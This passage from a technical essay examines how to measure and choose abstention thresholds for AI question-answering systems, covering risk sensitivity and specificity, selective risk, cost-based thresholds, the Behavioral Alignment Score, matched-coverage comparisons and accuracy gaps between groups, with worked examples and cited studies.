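The order is now right, and the reason is general. If a rule improves on one of the two rates without getting worse on the other, errors make up a smaller share of its answers and a larger share of its abstentions. The ratio of the first share to the second therefore falls, unless it was already zero.

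That guarantee doesn't hold when each of two rules is better on one rate. A rule that abstained on only 40 questions, all of them would-be errors, would have a selective risk of 160 / 960, or about 0.17. The running example has exactly the same selective risk, although this rule would let through twice as many errors and withhold no right answers. A rule that answered only the 50 questions on which the model was most confident, and got them all right, would have a selective risk of 0 while withholding 750 right answers.

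Relative risk also depends on the base error rate. The rates of 0.90 and 0.60 give 0.10 for the 5% model, 0.17 for the 20% model and 0.36 for the 50% model, so it is valid only for comparing rules on the same model and the same questions. The ratio of the *odds* of error is 0.44 / 6 = 0.07 for all three models, but StatPearls advises against odds ratios when the event is common, because readers tend to mistake them for relative risks and so exaggerate the difference.

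A ratio of this kind does not give the size of the risk. The StatPearls entry gives the example of a medicine that raises the yearly risk of a seizure from 0.057% to 0.16%, which is 2.8 times the risk but only about one extra seizure per 1,000 people. Likewise, the relative risk of error is 0.10 both for the 5% model, where 2.3% of answers are wrong, and for the better rule on the 20% model, where 9.3% are. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the selective risk itself.

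## Choosing a threshold when errors and abstentions have costs

A user who knows the selective risk knows how far to trust an answer. Most abstention rules compare a confidence score with a threshold, so whoever runs the system can change that risk by moving the threshold, without changing the model. The rates of 0.90 and 0.60 in the running example describe only one threshold. A higher one would stop more errors but also withhold more right answers. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many right answers to give up to stop one error.

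### How both rates move with the threshold

Suppose the model gives each of the 1,000 questions one of four confidence levels:

| Confidence | Questions | Would-be right | Would-be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 |

These scores are calibrated, meaning that the share of right answers at each level equals the stated confidence. A threshold of 0.65 withholds the two lowest levels, which contain 80 right answers and 120 wrong ones, and so gives the running example. Other thresholds give other pairs of rates:

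| Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Risk sensitivity | Risk specificity | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answer) | 800 | 200 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.40 | 775 | 125 | 0.969 | 0.375 | 0.344 |
| 0.65 | 720 | 80 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 0.85 | 570 | 30 | 0.713 | 0.850 | 0.563 |
| 1 (always abstain) | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

To draw these pairs as a curve, put risk sensitivity on the vertical axis and the share of wrong answers let through (1 minus risk specificity) on the horizontal axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the rule answers nothing. It climbs steeply to 0.71 while only 15% of the errors get through, reaches 0.90 at 40%, and then flattens towards the top right, where the rule answers everything. Abstaining at random would give the straight diagonal between the two corners. This is the receiver operating characteristic,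 or ROC, curve. (Plotting selective risk against coverage shows the same trade-off in another form.)

The area under the curve is 0.83 here. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

The area under the curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can stay the same when rescaling changes which answers pass a threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had the open model Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and then judge whether each answer was true. They used its probability of "True" as a confidence score, both raw and rescaled on 500 graded questions. The area was 0.779 for both scores because rescaling didn't change the order, but the same thresholds gave different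 points on the curve. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the raw score let through answers to 71.0% of the questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. The rescaled score let through 20.2%, with 23.0% wrong.

A better score raises the curve itself. When Terven and colleagues trained a separate scorer on 8,000 graded answers, the area under the curve rose to 0.852. At a threshold of 0.65, the scorer let through 41% of answers, about the same as the rescaled score's 40%, but the share of wrong ones fell from 23.0% to 16.2%. More right answers and fewer wrong ones got through, so both rates improved regardless of the base error rate.

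### What Youden's J assumes

The last column of the table is Youden's J, named after the statistician W. J. Youden:

J = risk sensitivity + risk specificity − 1

J is the height of the curve above the diagonal, which equals the share of right answers that pass the threshold minus the share of wrong answers that pass it. In the running example, J is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. J is convenient here because swapping the names "risk sensitivity" and "risk specificity" doesn't change it.

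Testers often choose the threshold with the highest J, which in the table is 0.85. J weights the two rates equally, but the groups behind them differ in size. Stopping one more error adds 1/200 to risk specificity, while withholding one more right answer takes 1/800 off risk sensitivity, so one error counts as much as four right answers. With a base error rate of 5% the ratio is 19 to 1, and at 50% it is 1 to 1. The weight of an error therefore depends only on how often the model is wrong, and a more accurate model gets a more cautious setting even if its errors do no more harm.

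A rule with the two rates reversed, 0.60 and 0.90, also has a J of 0.50. The running example gives 240 more right answers than that rule and 60 more wrong ones, so the two are equally good only for someone who thinks four additional right answers exactly offset one additional wrong answer.

### Chow's rule

The rule that bears Chow's name starts from the costs. Suppose a misread cheque costs a bank £10, sending one to a clerk costs £2, and a correct reading costs nothing. If the machine's reading has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p) × £10 on average. That is less than £2 when p is above 0.8. In general, the system should answer when

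p > 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error)

If abstaining costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer. The formula doesn't include the base error rate because a calibrated p already reflects it.

Terven and colleagues use a score that builds the price into the threshold. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns 0. The expected score for answering is

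p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

so answering pays when p is above t. At t = 0.75, one error cancels three right answers. At t = 0.9 it cancels nine.

The average score of a whole rule follows from its two rates and the base error rate b:

score = (1 − b)(1 − t) × risk sensitivity − b × t × (1 − risk specificity)

For the running example this comes to 0.72 − 0.80t, and for answering everything it is 0.80 − t. The table gives the score at each threshold for four prices:

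| Threshold | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answer) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.595 | 0.325 | 0.10 | −0.035 |
| 0.65 (running example) | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 1 (always abstain) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At t = 0.2, where an error loses a quarter of what a right answer earns, the running example scores 0.56 with the abstention rule and 0.60 without it. At t = 0.75, it scores 0.12 with the rule and 0.05 without it. The rule replaces 80 right answers and 120 wrong ones with abstentions, so the two scores are equal at t = 80 / 200 = 0.4.

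The 0.4 is the needless share of abstentions from the previous section. There is also an upper limit, because the rule beats always abstaining only when t is below 0.9, the share of its answers that are right. So a rule is worth using when t lies between its needless share and 1 minus its selective risk. For a model with a base error rate of 5% and the same risk sensitivity and specificity, that range is 0.76 to 0.98.

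A setting can beat "always answer" and still be worse than another setting. The running example beats "always answer" from t = 0.4 upwards, but it is the best setting in the table only for t between 0.55 and 0.75.

Some earlier measures are special cases of the score. Composite risk ranks rules in the same order as the score at t = 0.5, where an error and a needless abstention cost the same. At t = 1 − b, the model's own accuracy, the score equals b(1 − b) × J. In the running example, this is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.08, and the rule with the two rates reversed also scores 0.08.

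### Cut-offs in medical screening

Choosing an abstention threshold involves the same trade-off as choosing a cut-off for a blood test, where a lower cut-off finds more disease but sends more healthy people for a biopsy. A concentration in the blood isn't a probability, so a sensible cut-off depends on how common the disease is as well as on the harms of each mistake. If a model's confidence score is calibrated, the threshold depends only on the harms.

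Health services often set minimum rates instead of assigning costs. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2018) cites the NHS guideline for diabetic eye screening, 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which an earlier group had surpassed by using abstention. If wrong answers are treated as the positive cases, an abstention rule meets the same standard when it stops at least 85% of the errors and lets through at least 80% of the right answers. No threshold in the example meets both minimums, so meeting the standard would require a better confidence score. At 0.85, the rule stops exactly 85% of the errors but lets through only 71% of the right answers.

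Alexandari and colleagues use the term "bounded abstention" for cases where a designer fixes either the share of cases to withhold or the performance to reach, and they say this is the dominant case in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes a similar approach for language models, using a risk level set by the user instead of costs. People presumably find such targets easier to state than costs, but a target still implies relative costs. Requiring that at most 5% of answers be wrong raises the threshold in the example from 0.65 to 0.85. The system then gives up 150 right answers to stop 50 wrong ones, which makes sense only if an error is at least three times as bad as losing a right answer.

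Calibration can also fail when the cases change. Alexandari and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system trained when a disease was rare and still used during an outbreak, when its probabilities are no longer calibrated. Terven and colleagues saw a similar failure when they applied their rescaled score to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, without refitting it. Averaged over the same two thresholds, it scored −0.031 and the trained scorer scored −0.012, both worse than never answering, which scores zero.

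### Whether language models respond to a stated penalty

When a model abstains by saying so in its written answer, there may be no threshold to adjust. An operator can state the costs of errors and abstentions in the prompt, but this may not change when the model abstains.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested this with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four-option questions. In the harshest main setting, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8 and a refusal scored 0, so a model should have answered only if it was at least 89% sure. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stating these points in the prompt barely helped. The average score was −3.66 without them and −3.47 with them, both worse than refusing every question.

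In one extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. Yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. In a guessing game with the same payoffs but no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. So the models could do the arithmetic, but mostly failed to apply it while also working on a question.

Splitting the task into separate prompts raised the average score on GPQA considerably, to −1.31. The model answered in one prompt, estimated its confidence in another and weighed the payoffs in a third. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved with this method, but both still scored below zero. When a right answer gained 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, the method lowered the average from 0.35 to 0.30, because the models still refused some questions on which even a blind guess was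 worth making. Wu, Tam and colleagues sensibly suggest removing the option to refuse in such cases.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with a wider range of penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost λ points, so the threshold for answering was λ / (1 + λ), which reached 0.99 at the highest penalty, λ = 100. The models also stated their confidence. Their abstention rate hardly changed as the penalty rose, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

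Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's score at penalties of 10 or more from −0.54 to −0.09. (They divide scores by 1 + λ, which puts them on the same scale as the 1 − t score.) They conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it.

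I'm only partly convinced by that reading on this test.

At penalties of 10 or more, any answer with a stated confidence below 0.91 is replaced by an abstention, so much of the gain can come from abstaining more often, even if confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. All ten models still scored below zero with the threshold applied, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The models were also badly overconfident. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 0.91, and its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.84.

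Terven and colleagues found the same rigidity in Qwen3-14B. On 200 trivia questions, raising the threshold stated in the prompt from 0.60 to 0.95 lowered the model's coverage only from 78.0% to 75.0%, and about 44% of its answers were wrong at both settings. With their trained scorer and the threshold applied outside the model, coverage fell from 45.7% to 1.3%.

They also tried training the model itself by reinforcement learning on prompts with different thresholds. It became much more cautious overall, but its coverage still fell only from 29.8% to 24.5% over the same range. This may be because the method samples several responses to a question and rewards each one relative to the others. If all the responses are answers, a higher t lowers every reward by the same amount, so the change cancels out in the comparison. The model can learn about the penalty for an error only when the responses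 include both answers and abstentions.

For the models tested so far, setting the threshold outside the model looks much more dependable than describing it in the prompt. Not all models err towards answering. In Moon's study, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 97% of questions under a stated threshold of 50%. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may respond better.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

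A developer who publishes a model doesn't know how much an error will harm each user, so *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages over every possible threshold. The model answers each question and states a confidence s. An imagined user with threshold t accepts the answer if s is at least t, gaining 1 if it is right and losing t / (1 − t) if it is wrong. These are the payoffs of the earlier score divided by 1 − t, so they lead to the same decisions.

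With t spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average for one question is the integral of the payoff from 0 to s:

- right answer: s
- wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the mean of a model's scores on all questions. A right answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.9. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 0.5 confidence, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. A model that never answers gets a BAS of 0.

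The expected score is highest when the stated confidence s equals the true probability p of being right. The expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), and its slope with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p) / (1 − s), which is zero only at s = p.

BAS can differ between systems that have the same pair of rates. The calibrated scores in the running example have a BAS of 0.58. If the model inflated its four confidence levels to 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99, their order would stay the same, and a threshold of 0.90 would still give rates of 0.90 and 0.60. But BAS would fall to 0.47, because a user who set the threshold at 0.65 would receive every answer, including all 200 wrong ones.

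Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues found a case of this among twelve models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had similar accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%) and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama had stated near-certainty in more of its wrong answers. Recalibrating Llama's confidence on separate questions raised its BAS to 0.02, which is barely better than never answering.

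The penalty is so steep that one wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate the score, as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, which limits the loss from a single answer to 8.2 points, but a loss that large still lowers the average on a 60-question test by 0.14.

The steepness of the penalty depends on how the thresholds are weighted. When Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues gave high thresholds more weight, GPT-4o's score on competition mathematics fell from −5.06 to as low as −13.61. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) makes the penalty less steep. Integrating over the thresholds then gives a right answer with confidence s a score of 2s − s² and a wrong one −s². Both equal correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome, which is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. Their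 method therefore derives the Brier score from decisions, although they list such a derivation as something it lacks. The choice between the two scores depends on how much weight to give users for whom an error would be seriously harmful.

BAS also assumes that someone applies the threshold. It is calculated from the stated confidence, regardless of whether the system answered or abstained. Under a penalty of 100, a model that states a confidence of 0.6 and answers anyway gets the same BAS as one that states 0.6 and abstains, and only the two rates distinguish them.

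## Comparing rules and models fairly

Most people who calculate the two rates want to choose between systems. A developer may have a new abstention rule for an existing model, or a new model for an existing rule. A new rule doesn't change the answers the model would give if it never abstained, so both rules are tested on the same errors. Changing the model also changes which answers are wrong, and the two rates can then favour the worse system.

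### Two rules on one model

Suppose a second rule, B, abstains on 200 of the 1,000 questions, as does the rule in the running example, A. Of the model's 200 would-be errors, A withholds 120 and B withholds 134. Risk specificity is therefore 0.60 for A and 0.67 for B, but the gap might be due to chance, since another 1,000 questions would give somewhat different counts.

A 95% confidence interval gives a sense of how much luck could matter. If a tester repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval behaves well on small samples. For a rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

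[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives overlapping intervals of 0.53 to 0.67 for A and 0.60 to 0.73 for B. If the results came from two separate samples, equally good rules would show a gap this large about 15% of the time.

But these are not separate samples. Both rules faced the same 200 errors, and a tester can compare their decisions one by one:

| | B withholds | B lets through | Total |
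|---|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 116 | 4 | 120 |
| A lets through | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

The rules agree on 178 errors, so those errors don't show which rule is better. If the rules were equally good, the other 22 would split like coin tosses, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would be only 0.4%. This is McNemar's test, and it detects a difference that wasn't apparent from the overlapping intervals.

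The 800 would-be right answers need a separate test, since a rule can catch more errors by abstaining more. Rule B lets through 734 of them and rule A lets through 720. Suppose the rules disagree on 34, of which B alone lets through 24 and A alone lets through 10. If both rules were equally likely to let a right answer through, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 2%, so B looks better on both rates.

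Comparing several rules makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance. Terven and colleagues chose five comparisons before looking at the test results and used 99% intervals instead of 95%, which kept the chance of at least one false alarm across all five at about the usual 5%. A developer who tries twenty rules and reports the best takes neither precaution, so the reported difference is more likely to be due to chance.

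### How many errors the test contains

The denominator of risk specificity is the number of errors, which can be small even on a large test. A model with 95% accuracy makes only 10 errors on 200 questions. If a rule withholds 6 of those wrong answers, risk specificity is 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.83. The estimate of risk sensitivity is much more precise because it uses the other 190 questions. If the rule lets 171 of those answers through, risk sensitivity is 0.90, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.94.

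A tester would need about 4,000 questions to collect 200 errors from the 95% model. Risk specificity therefore becomes harder to measure as models improve, which is a problem because users are least likely to expect rare errors.

Selective risk has a similar weakness when a system answers very few questions. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting an error rate based on fewer than 50 answers.

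Even 50 answers give only a rough estimate of selective risk. The rule that answered only the 50 questions the model was most confident about got them all right, so its selective risk was 0, but the confidence interval extends up to 7%.

A tester could get more errors by choosing harder questions. That narrows the interval but changes the mix of cases, so the rate may no longer apply to the questions users ask.

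### Two models on one test

Now suppose the developer replaces the model. The new model corrects 100 of the 120 errors that the rule used to withhold, and it is confident enough in the corrected answers that the rule no longer withholds them. Nothing else changes.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 720 | 820 |
| Wrong answers given | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers withheld | 80 | 80 |
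| Wrong answers withheld | 120 | 20 |
| Coverage | 80% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 8.9% |
| Risk sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Risk specificity | 120 / 200 = 0.60 | 20 / 100 = 0.20 |

Users still see 80 errors and get 100 more right answers, so no user is worse off on any question. Yet risk specificity has fallen by two-thirds, and Youden's J has dropped from 0.50 to 0.11. The interval for the new rate is 0.13 to 0.29, far below the old rate, so the fall is not due to sampling error and more data wouldn't help.

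Risk specificity falls because its denominator, the set of would-be errors, has changed. The old model's errors included many that were easy to catch, which the new model no longer makes. On the 100 questions that both models would get wrong, the rule withholds 20 answers in each system, so risk specificity on these shared errors is 0.20 for both. A tester who has both models' would-be answers can always make this check, although it ignores errors that only one model makes.

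The same arithmetic can give a worse model a higher score. Suppose a cheaper model makes the same errors as the old one and also gets 100 questions wrong that the old one answered correctly. If the rule withholds all 100 new errors, risk specificity rises to 220 / 300 = 0.73, but users lose 100 right answers and still see 80 errors.

### The same problem in medicine

Risk sensitivity and risk specificity often change when the base error rate changes, although earlier sections held them fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* also treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes and leaves the exceptions aside as an advanced topic.

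A study that includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy people can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice. Ransohoff and Feinstein first described this problem in 1978, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). A pregnancy test, for instance, would look better at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or very probably not, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

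Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches a cut-off, and a slightly inaccurate measurement is most likely to misclassify people whose true level is close to the cut-off. Both rates therefore depend on how many people are near that cut-off.

Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection with a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers compare hospital patients with and without infections. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with cold symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the hospital figures, but only 50% of the time based on the population figures.

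Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, looked for this pattern in 6,909 studies of medical tests. Within each group of comparable studies, they compared the quarter with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence quarter, the odds that a test detected a sick person were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it gave a healthy person a negative result were 0.47 times as high. By those ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence. An earlier and much smaller review also found that specificity was lower at high prevalence, but it found no consistent change in sensitivity.

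Prevalence may stand in for severity, since patients at a specialist clinic are more likely to have the disease and tend to have more advanced disease. Murad and colleagues don't claim that prevalence itself causes the change.

If a wrong answer is the disease, replacing the old model followed the medical pattern, since errors became rarer and the rule caught a smaller share of them. The cause is a little different. In medicine the patients change, while here the questions stayed the same and changing the model changed which of them counted as cases. This is harder to avoid, because two blood tests can be tried on the same patients, with the same people ill, but two models answering the same questions still make different errors.

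### Matched coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* for comparing systems at the same coverage. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions, with 99% of those answers right, and another that answers 80%, with 90% right. The first answers 4.95% of all questions correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

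The remedy is to move one system's threshold until both answer the same share of questions, and then compare selective risk. In the example, the new model answers 90%. Lowering the old system's threshold from 0.65 to 0.40 raises its coverage to 90%, with 775 right answers and 125 wrong ones. Its selective risk is then 13.9%, compared with 8.9% for the new model, so the comparison now correctly favours the new model.

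A model that writes its own "I don't know" has no threshold to adjust, so Zhang and colleagues keep its coverage fixed and adjust the other system's threshold to match. If neither system has a threshold, they can still be compared when one answers more questions with a lower selective risk. That system would also be better at the other's coverage, because withholding some of its answers at random would leave its selective risk the same on average.

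Real pairs are often harder to compare. In the factual-knowledge benchmark from an earlier section, excluding partially correct replies, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 64% of the questions and got 8% of those answers wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 90% and got 24% wrong. To match Carbon's coverage, a filter on Fable would have to withhold another 26 answers per 100 questions, and 17 of those would have to be wrong to match Carbon's selective risk as well. The published counts aren't enough to determine whether any filter could do that.

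### Better answers or better abstentions

Even at matched coverage, a lower selective risk has two possible sources. Zhang and colleagues separate them with a formula. Let r₀ be the starting model's error rate without abstention and c the coverage:

selective risk = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis

G_ans is the number of errors the new system corrects minus the number of right answers it spoils, all divided by the number of questions it answers. G_dis is the share of its abstentions that fall on questions the starting model got wrong.

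At 90% coverage, the old model with the lower threshold has a G_ans of 0 and a G_dis of 0.75, because 75 of its 100 withheld answers are wrong. The new model has a G_ans of 100 / 900 = 0.11 and a G_dis of 0.20. It is much worse at choosing when to abstain, so its advantage comes entirely from answering better.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in real models. They studied TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. Averaged over the nine combinations, 84.3% of the trained models' abstentions fell on questions that the starting model had got wrong. A filter on the starting model did just as well, at 84.6%, when it used a strong confidence score based on whether several sampled replies agree in meaning. With a weak score, the figure was 59.5%. So training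 a model to abstain gave little or no advantage in choosing *when* to abstain, and the lower selective risk came from better answers.

They then trained models only to answer correctly and added a filter. At the same coverage as TruthRL, this combination had a lower selective risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage came from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the combination was slightly worse on average.

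G_dis scores each abstention by the answer the starting model would have given, so it can count a needless abstention as justified. This happens when the model learned the answer during training but still abstains. Detecting these cases would require forcing the trained model to answer.

### Risk-coverage curves and their area

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every coverage the threshold allows, so it shows how rules compare beyond a single matched coverage. In the running example, selective risk is 5% at 60% coverage, 10% at 80%, 13.9% at 90% and 20% at 100%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage, along with the area under the whole curve (AURC). AURC is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. In the running example it is about 0.074, compared with 0.20 for abstaining at random.

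Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this area gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. Take ten questions, ordered from most to least confident, and a model that gets two of them wrong:

| Position of the two errors | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
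| 1st and 10th | 80% | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5th and 6th | 80% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Both rows have the same accuracy and the same chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one, but AURC is twice as high in the first row. When the top-ranked answer is wrong, selective risk is 100% if the system answers one question and 50% if it answers two, and the error still counts toward selective risk as the system answers more.

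The last column is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the *generalised* risk-coverage curve. Generalised risk divides the wrong answers given by all questions instead of by the questions answered, so it is 80 / 1,000 = 8% in the running example. The area has a simple formula, in which a is the model's accuracy and A is the area under the ROC curve:

AUGRC = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

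For the running example, AUGRC is 0.166 × 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.047, so on average over all coverages, 4.7% of questions get a wrong answer. Improving either accuracy or the ranking always lowers AUGRC, but it does not always lower AURC.

Traub and colleagues show that the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters on real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than another, yet had a worse AURC. This was due to a few very confident errors, out of 446, on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC may therefore amplify grading errors. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

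They compared the scores in pairs on 500 resampled versions of each test set, at a 5% significance level, and concluded that the rankings under both measures were stable. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a researcher can make even a tiny difference statistically significant by creating enough resamples. The objection to AURC doesn't depend on this evidence, since the ten-question example is enough to show the flaw.

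Someone who plans to answer only the most confident tenth of cases has good reason to care about confident errors. When the intended use is known, as it is here, Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk at the chosen setting. They reserve the area under the curve for comparing methods in general.

### Distance from an ideal selector

One can also compare a system with the best possible abstention rule for the same model, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. If the model is 80% accurate on 1,000 questions, all the accepted answers would be right up to 80% coverage. At 90% coverage, 800 of the 900 accepted answers, or 88.9%, would be right.

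Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. They show that it can be no larger than the sum of five terms:

- noise in the cases themselves, which no model could predict;
- the limits of a model too simple for the task;
- ranking error, where the confidence score puts cases in the wrong order;
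- sampling error from a finite test set;
- everything else, such as imperfect training or a change in the cases after deployment.

Only a better ordering reduces the ranking error, so rescaling the confidence scores rarely helps.

At 80% coverage, the running example has a gap of 10 percentage points. Whether a better rule could close it depends on which term is responsible. If an answer at confidence 0.75 has a 75% chance of being correct, and no other information would improve that estimate, the ordering is already perfect and 0.60 is the best risk specificity available at that coverage. If some feature of the question would reveal which answers are wrong, a better rule could reduce the gap. The four counts are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which one applies.

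The gap is also unsuitable for ranking models, because each model has its own ideal. At 90% coverage, the new model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the old model, but it is 8.9 points short of its ideal, while the old model is 2.8 points short.

### What the two rates add

When two rules are applied to the same model at the same coverage, selective risk and the two rates always rank the rules in the same order. The rule that gives fewer wrong answers must give more right ones, so both of its rates are higher.

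When the models differ, selective risk and the area metrics mix the quality of the answers with the quality of the abstentions. A model that is 91% accurate but has a random confidence score has an AUGRC of 0.045, slightly better than the running example's 0.047. Its risk specificity and risk sensitivity would add up to 1 at every threshold, which would show that the score is useless. Similarly, the new model's risk specificity of 0.20 is poor evidence that the model is bad, but it is useful for judging the abstention rule. The rule catches 20 of the remaining 100 errors, while a random rule with the same number of abstentions would catch 10. The developer's next task is to improve the confidence score.

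An area under a curve also covers thresholds that nobody uses. Two hospitals could run the same model with the same AUGRC, but one could have a risk specificity of 0.375 with its threshold set at 0.40, and the other 0.85 with its threshold set at 0.85. Patients are affected by the threshold in use, so a report on a working system needs to include the rates at that threshold. Publishing the four counts for each system would let readers calculate the rates, the coverage and the selective risk.

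### Differences between groups

Overall figures can also hide a rule that works for most people and fails for some. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues at Stanford AI Lab demonstrated this in their 2021 paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. One of their tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then confidently rules out fluid in patients who have it but don't have a drain yet, and who still need treatment.

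Across five datasets, average accuracy rose reliably as the threshold went up, but accuracy in the worst-served group often did not. It fell when the task was classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, it sometimes fell and never rose by more than 10 points until the system was answering so few cases that the figures became noisy.

An invented split of the running example has the same pattern. Suppose the 1,000 cases are X-rays, and 100 of them show fluid without a drain:

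| | Fluid, no drain | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 20 | 700 | 720 |
| Wrong answers given | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Right answers withheld | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Accuracy without abstention | 40% | 84% | 80% |
| Accuracy of answers given | 29% | 96% | 90% |
| Risk sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Risk specificity | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

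Abstention raises overall accuracy from 80% to 90%, but it lowers accuracy for the untreated patients from 40% to 29% and widens the gap between the groups from 44 points to 67.

Selective risk by group would show that gap but not its cause. Risk sensitivity and risk specificity show that the rule contributes to the gap as well as the model. For untreated patients, the two rates add up to 0.67, so abstaining at random would do better. Because this group is small, its risk specificity is also a rough estimate, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.28, and a tester may need to collect more cases from it.

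Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of confidence distributions, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if the model is right at least half the time in that group, and reduces it otherwise. Two common confidence scores were especially overconfident on wrong answers in the worst-served groups. The most promising remedy they tried was to train the model for similar accuracy in every group before adding an abstention rule. This requires knowing the relevant groups in advance and labelling every training case by group.

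## What the original experiments show

Shen and Kejriwal introduced the two rates in 2023 and used them to test their own abstention rule. Their 2024 paper reprints most of the figures and adds a study of questions with up to fifteen choices. They tested two models that are now outdated. One was an ensemble built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that scores a fixed list of options instead of writing text, and the other was GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT. The results don't show how current systems would perform, but the 2023 paper includes enough figures for a reader to check most of its claims.

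### Benchmarks and abstention rules

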